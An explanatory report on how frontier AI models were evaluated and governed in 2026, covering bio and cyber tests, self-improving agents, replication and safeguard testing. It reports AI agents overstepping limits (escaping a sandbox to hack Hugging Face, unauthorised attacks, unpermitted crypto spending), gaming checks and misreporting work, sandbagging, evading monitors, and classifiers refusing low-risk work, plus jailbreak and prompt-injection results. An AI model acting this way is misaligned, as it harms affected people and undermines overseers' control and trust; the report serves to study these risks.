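The cheapest test is a set of questions with known answers. OpenAI chooses in advance a score on each set that would suggest a model may have reached a threshold. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four such tests for the High threshold in biology. For three of them, the chosen score is roughly that of an expert who does better than 80% of other experts. For the fourth, which tests tacit knowledge, it is the score that the experts' most common answers would get.

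| Test | Questions | Score that suggests High | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column is there because Astra refuses some questions about dangerous biology, and a refusal can hide knowledge that a jailbreak might bring out. In the tacit-knowledge test, Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly, below the line of 48. OpenAI then counted another 16 refusals and partial answers as correct, which raised the score to 54 and put it above the line. Counting them as correct gives an upper limit, which is safer when the purpose is to rule out a danger. Testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without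 the training to refuse, is more informative, and OpenAI did this in its tests for Critical.

Answering questions is also different from doing the work. A person may know why a cell culture failed and still ruin the next one.

Expert red-teaming comes closer to real use. Specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and judge the quality of that help. *CB Threat Models* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview probably crossed CB-1, partly because it could give specific information that saved even experts substantial time. But experts know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so a novice may get much less help than these sessions show the model can provide.

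Outside testing can also give a more mixed picture than a single score. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, found that Astra scored 57.8% on a virology test, the highest score SecureBio had seen on that test. Astra did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on two other tests, scoring 65.9% to Sol's 66.5% on one and 61.6% to Sol's 67.6% on the other.

### Trials with novices

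The most direct way to measure uplift is an experiment with people. Researchers give some volunteers an AI model and the others only the internet, then compare how many in each group succeed. Random assignment makes it unlikely that a difference in talent explains the result.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, run between June and August 2025, in which 153 novice volunteers attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble a workflow for building a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the workflow (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

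The trial recorded only nine successes, too few to show whether the AI helped or hurt. The success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with the AI, but a standard 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +7 points, so the trial is compatible with AI doubling a novice's chances. Reliably detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take more than 300 people in each group.

The AI group did better in four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the other group. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, although the interval includes no benefit.

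The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence about GPT-6 Astra, which came out more than a year after the trial began. Experiments of this kind take months to run and analyse, so a developer that waited for each result would usually have replaced the model by the time the result arrived. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology partly because of its results on question sets, and says that later laboratory studies could lead it to revise that classification.

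### Cyber ranges

Cybersecurity tests can be more realistic because the target is itself software. A cyber range is a simulated network that a model can attack without hurting anyone. The model has to find its own way in, steal credentials and move from one machine to the next, so answering isolated questions is not enough.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network that takes an attacker 32 steps to take over. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compared several models on this network, with the same limit of 10 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. GPT-4o, from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. The best single attempt, with a higher token limit, reached step 22. In April 2026 the institute reported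 that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts.

Progress looks sudden when a test requires a long chain of steps. If a model had a 90% chance of completing each step, and the steps were independent, it would complete all 32 about 3% of the time. At 95% per step, it would do so 19% of the time, and at 99%, 72%. Real steps are not independent, but a developer should still look at partial progress, because a model that never finishes the range may be only slightly less reliable at each step than one that often does.

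Ranges can overstate the danger, since the institute's network had no defenders watching for an intruder. They can also understate it by limiting how many tokens a model can use. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and an attacker needs no special skill to raise it further. OpenAI's framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because somebody may later build a better scaffold.

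### Marginal risk

A test score says what a model can do, but the case for restricting it depends on what it adds. For a single attempt at some harmful task, the marginal risk of a release is

marginal risk = P(success with the new model) − P(success with what the attacker already has).

The trial by Hong and colleagues estimated exactly this difference for laboratory work, with the internet as the baseline.

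Suppose that an amateur who tries to break into a hospital's network succeeds 2% of the time with a search engine and free tools, 5% of the time with the best model already available to download, and 6% of the time with a new model. These figures are invented. For every 10,000 attempts, the new model adds 400 break-ins compared with the search engine and free tools, and 100 compared with the downloadable model.

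Both calculations are correct, but the smaller figure assumes that the amateur would otherwise have used the downloadable model. Many non-specialists would not, because they lack the hardware or don't know how to set up the model. For them, the true baseline may be closer to 2%. A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to prefer the stronger baseline, since it gives the smaller figure, so the developer should say who it assumes would use the downloadable model.

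A release may also change the number of attempts. If an easy app leads 15,000 people to try instead of 10,000, successful break-ins rise from 500 with the downloadable model to 900 with the new one. The release then adds 400 break-ins, even though each attempt is only one percentage point more likely to succeed. This matters most for general availability, where the developer has made trying as easy as possible.

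Comparing each release only with the last one lets small increases add up to a large one. If a rule allows each new model to raise the chance of success by up to one percentage point, ten releases could raise it from 2% to 12% without breaking the rule. The same can happen across an industry when every company compares its model with its competitors' latest.

A fixed baseline shows a developer how far the total risk has risen. OpenAI uses one for its High threshold in biology, comparing the help a novice gets from a model with the help available from 2021 tools. But a fixed baseline doesn't show whether withholding a model would reduce that risk. If anyone can download a model that gives attackers a 12% chance of success, withholding an equally capable one prevents little. To judge whether a restriction would still help, a developer also needs to compare the model with the tools available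 now.

OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. The minimum level of protection therefore depends on the least careful competitor. Several changes could also each seem too small to matter but together meaningfully increase the overall risk.

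### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

When tests are this uncertain, a developer may treat a model as dangerous before proving that it is. OpenAI classed its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, though it acknowledged in *ChatGPT agent* that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It later said in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity.

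Let q be the probability that the model is over the threshold, L the loss from releasing it without stronger safeguards if it is, and C the loss from adding those safeguards if it isn't. Adding them is worthwhile when qL is greater than (1 − q)C. If L is 100 times C, a probability of about 1% is enough. Nobody knows these numbers well, and C is not zero, because safeguards also hinder people who repair software. But if the harm would be severe enough, a developer should not wait to add safeguards until it is nearly sure the model is over the threshold.

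On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. Early results looked strong, and OpenAI had no evidence that the model was safely below that threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. On 18 August, OpenAI still called the evidence preliminary in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

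By 1 September, OpenAI had moved from a precautionary classification to a positive finding. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) said that Astra met the threshold, making it the first model OpenAI placed at Critical. Astra's biology rating remained precautionary, and OpenAI judged that the model had not reached High for self-improvement.

The strongest evidence for the cyber rating came from experiments on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code, debugging tools and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised it for safety but could not offer ideas or steer its research. Astra broke out of a browser in 29 hours, but the experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. OpenAI asked it to attack the official version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate experiment, Astra took at most 12 hours to turn an unknown flaw in a hardened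 operating system into full control of the machine.

Irregular, an outside security firm, tested Astra on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of its attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

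OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". The model broke only one browser and one operating system, and Irregular's results suggest that the best-protected systems withstood attack. OpenAI had to infer from a few impressive successes that the model could break many such systems. That inference seems reasonable, since a model that can break two such targets without human guidance can probably break others, and an attacker could let it run for much longer than OpenAI did. But a strict reading of the definition could have supported a rating of High, and the framework leaves that judgement to OpenAI.

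The framework was also not ready for this result. It required OpenAI to halt development at Critical until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but was still rewriting it when the evidence about Astra came in. The company therefore worked out what a Critical model needs while it had one waiting for release, which is a bad time to set a standard. In November it also rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* (2026).

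### When a model outgrows its tests

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at its lowest effort setting. That test involves turning 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI also retired two older tests that it had used to check for High capability in cybersecurity, because recent models had saturated them.

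A perfect score may partly reflect memory. In one ExploitBench task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI then built a more convincing test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

Saturation mostly undermines claims that a model is below a threshold. To support such a claim, a developer has to show that its model fails a task that any model over the threshold could do. Once the model passes every task, the developer has no such evidence, though the tasks may have been too easy to show that the model is over the threshold. The developer can then only build harder tests or, as a precaution, classify the model as over the threshold. OpenAI did both with Astra.

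Astra still scores below the line for Critical capability in biology on all four of OpenAI's tests, none of which it has saturated. The tests, three of them new, are built on experimental data about proteins and viruses. In one, the model predicts how changes to a human protein affect its function. Astra scored 0.40, where 1 is perfect prediction and the line was 0.60. These results are more useful than another perfect score, but OpenAI calls the lines preliminary and based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The tests also measure skills related to weapons work rather than the work itself.

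A low score can mislead in other ways. In one of the tests that OpenAI retired, the model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some earlier versions of Astra worked out that only one would, because a variable in the test's software had "single_true" in its name. Astra itself scored 0%, against 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is strange because Astra was stronger in most other respects.

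Every test of this kind also depends on the model trying to do well. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform on a test, could do so without its monitors detecting it. Because Astra was following instructions, this is not evidence that it held back in the biology tests. But as models get better at hiding deliberate underperformance, developers will need more than a low score to show that a model is below a threshold.

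## Systems that can change their own code or obtain computing power

Thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks mostly concern what a malicious person could do with a model. Developers also worry about what a system might do without such a person, especially if it can improve itself or get more resources. People often group four different abilities of this kind under the term "self-improvement".

| Ability | What the system needs | Where it is practical |
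|---|---|---|
| Editing its scaffold | Permission to write to its own files | On any home computer that runs an agent |
| Updating its weights | A copy of the weights and hardware for training | Inside AI companies, or wherever someone has downloaded an open model |
| Helping to train a successor | Research code, data and a large computing budget | Mostly inside AI companies |
| Acquiring accounts, money or servers | A way past identity and payment checks, or an owner who has already passed them | Wherever a user gives an agent a login or a bank card |

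An ordinary ChatGPT subscriber can install an agent that edits its own scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools, and can give the agent a bank card, which it could use to pay for computing power. The subscriber cannot let the model update its own weights, because those stay on OpenAI's servers.

### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

In the 2000s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change would help. Nobody could build a useful one, because it is practically impossible to prove that a change to an AI system will help. For example, a new search tool may improve one model's performance and worsen another's.

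Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tested an agent's changes to its own code instead of requiring proof that they would help. They started with a simple coding agent that had one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The agent read the logs of its failures on a set of programming problems, proposed one improvement, and wrote it into its own code. This produced a new agent, which then attempted the problems. The program added the new agent to an archive if it ran and could still edit code, and discarded it otherwise.

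The archive is the part based on Darwinian evolution. In each of 80 rounds, the program picked a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working offspring. Mediocre agents always had some chance of being picked, so a change that looked useless at first could lead to a better agent many rounds later.

The best agent solved 50.0% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test built from real software repairs, while the original solved 20.0%. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Results were worse when Zhang and colleagues had a fixed agent make all the changes, and also when they removed the archive, so that each agent could only build on the latest version.

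These gains came entirely from the scaffold, because the underlying model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench runs) stayed the same. The agents also could not change how the program chose parents or kept its archive. Zhang and colleagues imagined agents that rewrite their own training scripts, but left that for later because training a model costs so much. They also assumed that an agent that is better at programming problems is better at improving itself, which is plausible but not certain.

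A better scaffold can matter as much as a better model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate on SWE-bench by almost 40% compared with the best model using a basic scaffold. The gap has since narrowed, though the institute isn't sure why.

Researchers have since removed some of the limits. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. In two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, the procedure for making changes can itself be changed, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). If an agent rewrites its tools during use, a test done before release can become out of date even if the agent's developer and owner change nothing.

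An agent that can edit its own code may also be able to edit the checks on it. Sakana AI, whose staff worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, described an experiment in which the program was supposed to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they had not used. One agent got a perfect score without fixing the fault, by removing the markers that the checking code relied on. The researchers noticed only because they could trace every change.

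### OpenClaw on the home computer

The Darwin Gödel Machine ran under human supervision in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from other systems. OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, reached the public in late January 2026 without either safeguard. By May it had 373,000 stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, according to the online guide *OpenClaw*. Stars are bookmarks, so they do not measure how many people run it, but few projects have collected so many so quickly.

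OpenClaw keeps its memory, instructions and "skills" (small add-ons that teach it new tasks) as plain text files on the owner's machine. Its documentation tells owners to treat the folder holding these files as the assistant's memory and back it up. According to the documentation, the agent runs skills on the host machine, and a feature called heartbeats keeps background tasks going. An agent that can write files and run commands can therefore change its own instructions and give itself new tools. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a research group's page about its own agents, describes this as their appeal because they can install the tools they need and fix the bugs they encounter.

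OpenClaw can also change its own settings. ClawHub's *Claw Config* (2026), a listing in a marketplace for skills, describes an add-on for doing this. An automated audit in May gave the add-on a warning because it can change settings permanently and has gaps in its protections against overreach. The audit advises owners to treat any change to passwords, permitted commands or the choice of model as a serious administrative act. The choice of model matters because much of an agent's caution comes from the model's training, so an agent that switches to a less careful model changes its safeguards even though no weights are modified.

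*Making OpenClaw Self-Aware* (lispmeister, 2026) suggests having the agent write improvements to its own code while a person decides whether to merge them into the running version. It also suggests using a second agent to work on the first. Human review makes sense when the reviewer is a programmer, but a non-specialist asked to approve 200 lines of code can only guess whether to accept them.

OpenClaw is still far from runaway self-improvement. It cannot retrain a model that a company hosts, and most of the changes its owners want are routine, such as connecting it to another calendar. The practical danger is that the agent gradually gains more access than its owner remembers granting.

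### Models that help to build the next model

Developers set thresholds for a model's ability to do AI research because a model that speeds up research could shorten the time available to make its successors safe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model High for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The Critical level is fully automated AI research. Signs of this would be an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

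Google DeepMind's 2025 framework had one level for AI that has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and another for a system that can replace any of Google's AI research teams at about the same cost. Anthropic's test is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

A doubling is harder to reach than it sounds. Suppose a model takes over a share p of the work in a research project and does it k times as fast as people did. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

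speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

To double the pace of a project, a model that works instantly must do half of all the work, and a model ten times as fast as people must do about 56%. If coding makes up 30% of a project and the model instantly does 80% of the coding, it does 24% of the work, and the project goes only 1.3 times as fast. Projects also include time spent waiting for experiments to finish, so a shortage of chips can limit the pace however capable the model is.

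This is why impressive figures about AI-written code do not show that a threshold has been crossed. Direct measurements of the pace of progress come late, because a company can confirm that progress doubled for a year only when the year is over, and by then it has probably released several models. Faster progress can also have other causes. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that a recent change in Anthropic's trend line on a general capabilities index might partly reflect the company catching up with OpenAI in resources.

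OpenAI relies more on tests of the model. In one, the model reads the code and logs of failed experiments at OpenAI and has to find out why they failed. In another, it writes small programs that must run faster than a reference version on an OpenAI chip. In harder tests, it has to cut the training time of a small language model, improve an existing model with a fixed budget, and compete on machine-learning problems. The test on improving an existing model comes closest to a model updating its own weights, although the weights in that test belong to another model.

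In July 2026 OpenAI reported that none of its GPT-5.6 models reached High for self-improvement, and in September it reported the same for GPT-6 Astra. In November it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High, and this became the first model with that rating to go on public sale. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach High. thezvi was struck by a very large jump on the test of training speed, but did not think the tests gave a complete assessment unless OpenAI also drew on its staff's experience of using the model.

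InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reported that anyone with a ChatGPT Plus subscription can use GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's system card describes two main dangers. A model that does research could corrupt it, for example by altering test results, leaving flaws in research software or misleading the researchers, and the damage could carry over into later models. Research agents might also obtain passwords or model weights and run without permission. Both dangers are greatest inside OpenAI, where the model works on the company's own code, which it does not do when helping a subscriber with a spreadsheet.

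Restricting public access would therefore do little to reduce the dangers OpenAI names, because the company could keep running the same model internally without outsiders knowing. Public release does add one risk, since rival developers and amateurs can use the model to speed up their own research, perhaps with weaker precautions. But a threshold for AI research should mainly govern a company's own use of a model, and it should apply before the company considers release.

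### Copying itself to new computers

Autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself to new computers and keeps running without human help, depends on acquiring resources. RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, divides replication into four parts: acquiring resources, obtaining model weights, installing a copy on new computers, and keeping it running there for a long time. It has 86 tasks in 20 families.

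Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the task families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it did so in nine families. Models could rent servers from cloud companies and copy poorly protected weights, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The institute concluded that none of the five was a credible threat.

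Ten attempts is a generous allowance because, if attempts are independent, a model needs only about a 7% chance on each one to have an even chance of succeeding at least once. A system that fails nine times at a task such as writing a program loses only time, but a few failed identity checks may close the account.

The institute's later *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows success on its self-replication tests rising from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. According to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*, the tasks at which models had improved included passing identity checks, a weak point in RepliBench. But these were simplified tasks in controlled environments, so a model loose on the internet would not necessarily have a 60% chance of establishing itself. It would have to get past companies' fraud departments, and its copies would have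 to cover their running costs. The institute had no evidence of any model spontaneously trying to replicate.

The newest models in that study date from October 2025, more than a year before GPT-6.2 Astra, so the figures are better evidence of a rapid rise than of what current models can do.

What a system needs to copy itself depends on where its model runs. An OpenClaw agent is mostly a folder of text files, which is easy to copy, but its model usually runs on a company's servers. Each copy therefore needs a working account, which the company can close. A system that includes its own model weights doesn't need an account, but models small enough to run on a single computer are also less able to overcome other obstacles to copying themselves.

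Cloud and payment companies create most of those obstacles. Laws against money laundering require banks and payment firms to identify their customers. Cloud companies usually ask for a payment card and a phone number, limit how many specialised chips a new account can rent, and shut down accounts that look fraudulent. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making cloud companies verify their foreign customers. These measures were not designed to stop runaway software, and criminals with stolen identities regularly get past them.

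Imperfect checks can be enough to stop a system from spreading copies of itself. Let r be the average number of new copies that each copy makes before somebody shuts it down. If r is below 1, the copies die out, and one original leads to an average total of 1/(1 − r) copies, including itself, which is five at r = 0.8. If r is above 1, the number of copies tends to grow. If a system could reach r = 1.2 but cloud companies block half of its attempts, r falls to 0.6 and the average total is 2.5 copies. If the system could reach r = 3, blocking half of its attempts leaves r at 1.5, and the copies keep spreading. These numbers are invented, but they show why checks that work well against today's systems could fail rather suddenly against better ones.

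A larger gap is that the checks apply when somebody opens an account, and an agent with a human owner seldom needs to open one. Bau Lab's agents run on rented servers that a researcher can start with a single command, and presumably a person with a valid card pays for them. The UK institute has also found that people increasingly entrust agents with important tasks such as transferring assets. According to *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026), an OpenAI research agent spent test cryptocurrency without permission in October 2026 and left the spending out of its report. A bank's identity check would not have caught this, because the wallet was already available to the agent.

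### Vetting the user does not fix the system

Identity checks are not enough to prevent serious incidents. AI companies know who their employees are, train them and monitor what they do, yet the most serious incident of 2026 began when OpenAI's own staff ran an authorised test.

In July OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit flaws in software. The agents escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions over five days and believe the agents were looking for the answers to the test. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with that kind of test.

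OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It said that the main model involved was an internal one with reduced safeguards, and according to Inc. Russia (2026), the task was almost impossible to complete. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often a public product would misbehave. It is still worrying, because nobody had asked for an attack on another company and people buy powerful agents to do difficult tasks. The agents badly damaged trust while pursuing a better test score and, as far as the investigators could tell, were not trying to replicate themselves.

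The UK AI Security Institute measured similar behaviour in a simulation. It gave GPT-6 Astra cybersecurity tasks with limits on what it was allowed to attack, then counted how often it completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which was given fewer tests. Some of these attacks came after an explicit instruction that anything not listed was off limits. In some runs, Astra wrote in its reasoning that a step was out of bounds, then took it anyway because it seemed harmless or because no rule specifically forbade it.

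No real system was attacked, and the institute had switched off OpenAI's usual safeguards. Astra may also have suspected that the targets were fake, which may have made it less careful than it would be with real ones. But that is little comfort, since the agents in July treated a real company's servers as part of a test. The increase from GPT-5.5 to Astra is the most worrying part, because more capable models were worse at following limits in this test.

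In late September, OpenAI scrapped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, in October. In tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave false accounts of what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

Customers want a model that finishes its tasks, and this one had become less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up early. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, found it hard to balance persistence against staying within limits. This is hard because training that rewards a model for getting past obstacles may not distinguish between a deliberate restriction and a technical fault. A developer that measures only completed tasks will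 therefore tend to produce a model that oversteps its limits.

Selling the model only to vetted customers would not have fixed this fault. It might have made the harm worse, because trusted customers tend to give their software more access. The decision to release a system has to depend on how the system behaves as well as on who will use it.

Holding the owner of an agent responsible for containing it is reasonable when the owner is a company with a security team. It is much less reasonable when the owner is a member of the public, given how much trouble OpenAI has had containing its own agents. On 20 September, after the company had tightened its security, an agent that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot during a training run. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for more than two hours before anyone stopped it.

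### From the pause to GPT-6.2

After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and paused all other uses of them that involved tools. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access cut off, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws that the agents found. This was a good test, but it is worrying that those flaws existed.

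Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that on 16 October OpenAI disclosed four further incidents involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical but had discovered them only months after they happened. A week later the research groups METR and Redwood Research said that an earlier review of OpenAI's internal systems had found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

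On 16 November California sued OpenAI. The state alleges that the company admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of these incidents public. The allegations are unproven, and the count does not measure successful attacks. OpenAI denies neglecting safety and says that every large developer faces such risks. It may well be right about other developers, which would be a reason to examine them too.

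OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the next day. According to its system card, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it acts as intended, particularly on long tasks with tools. It was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That is milder than inventing work, but uncomfortably close to one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. Jain's published remarks about that decision describe the standard without giving a number, so outsiders cannot tell by how much GPT-6.2 exceeded it.

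An estimate of how often an agent exceeds its authority would help, but supporting one would take a lot of testing. If users give an agent 10 million tasks a day and it exceeds its authority once in every 100,000, there will be 100 incidents a day. A developer that runs n test tasks and sees no violations can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000 with that confidence, it would need about 300,000 test tasks without a violation, and the tasks would have to resemble what customers actually do.

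The calculation also depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Conflicting results from outside evaluators led thezvi to suspect that it also held back on some biology tests, though evaluators can disagree for more ordinary reasons. If a model recognises tests, even 300,000 clean runs are weak evidence of how it will behave with customers. Developers then need evidence from real use, which they can get first from their own staff. OpenAI says that since GPT-6 Astra, a model must pass an alignment evaluation before employees may use it. That check would have come too late for the agent in September, which was still in training.

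Outside inspection is another source of evidence. In November OpenAI announced a pilot programme that gives Apollo Research, METR and two other groups access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will look for signs of sabotage and of attempts to hide unwanted behaviour. According to Inc. Russia, Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons. Those limits are understandable, but they allow OpenAI to steer inspectors away from its worst runs.

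A developer that still has doubts about a model's conduct can release it without the ability to spend money, open accounts or change settings, and enforce those limits in software that the model cannot edit. This works only while the developer or an administrator controls the scaffold. An OpenClaw owner can connect the same model through the API and restore every power that the developer's app withheld.

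## Testing the safeguards that general users meet

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Anthropic released one model in two forms in June 2026: Claude Fable 5, with safeguards, for the public, and Claude Mythos, without them, for trusted organisations. Capability tests could not justify treating the two differently, because the underlying abilities were the same. The case for the public release rested on the claim that ordinary users could not reach the most dangerous of those abilities. Any developer that sells a model above a capability threshold to the public has to make this claim, and supporting it requires testers who try hard to break the safeguards.

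Developers combine several layers of safeguards because each one sometimes fails.

| Layer | How it works | Main measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Training makes the model decline harmful requests | Share of harmful requests that still get a useful answer | Persistent users can often get past it |
| Input and output classifiers | Separate programs read requests and answers and block dangerous ones | Share of harmful exchanges caught, share of harmless ones blocked, and cost | They cover only the fields the developer chose |
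| Account monitoring | Software and staff look for suspicious patterns in an account's history | Share of abusive accounts found, and how soon | It may act after the user has the answer |
| Rapid repair | The developer fixes a jailbreak after learning of it | Time from report to working fix | Somebody has to find and report the jailbreak |

### What the measures can tell a developer

The simplest test is to send a model a list of harmful requests and count how many it answers. The result depends heavily on whether the tester keeps trying after a refusal. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models with both single requests and longer conversations. Anthropic's Claude models failed in a low single-digit percentage of single requests, but in 11% to 16% of conversations.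 The failure rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% to 73%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high failure rate on single requests but the lowest of all in conversations, about 8%, so a buyer who looked only at the single-request results would have ranked it wrongly.

Settings can also affect how often safeguards fail. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast failed in 88% of the longer conversations with its reasoning mode off, which is the default, and in roughly half as many with it on. Few non-specialists would guess that this setting affects safety.

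Developers can easily get a high detection rate by blocking too much, so they also have to report how many harmless requests they refuse. Anthropic deliberately accepts some wrongful refusals. Its cyber classifiers for Fable 5 let a request through only if it looks clearly safe, and this "safety margin" is wider than for earlier models. Fable 5 therefore refuses many requests that Anthropic considers low-risk, such as searches for flaws that other tools can already find. It also refuses most professional penetration testing, until Anthropic has a better way to recognise legitimate testers.

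The number of hours an expert needs to find a working jailbreak is a better guide to how well safeguards hold up against a determined attacker. The most worrying kind is a universal jailbreak, a reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a field. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker using its automated tools would have to spend to find a technique that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such technique for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost for those two above $14,000.

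The lower figures are more informative than the higher ones. A model that someone can break for $58 is certainly weak. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 1,500 attacks for each model, but a model that survived them may still break under an attack nobody tried. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, and says a skilled attacker could probably find many more ways to break the models.

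Some attacks reach a user's agent through a web page or email that contains hidden instructions. The security company Gray Swan (2026) tests for these attacks in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of 17 public benchmarks. Within 15 attacks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon followed a hidden instruction 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did so 94.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. iAfrica also reports that protections against chemical and biological misuse weakened when testers persisted. Gray Swan works privately for AI companies and developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, but it funds its public tests itself and publishes the results for others to check.

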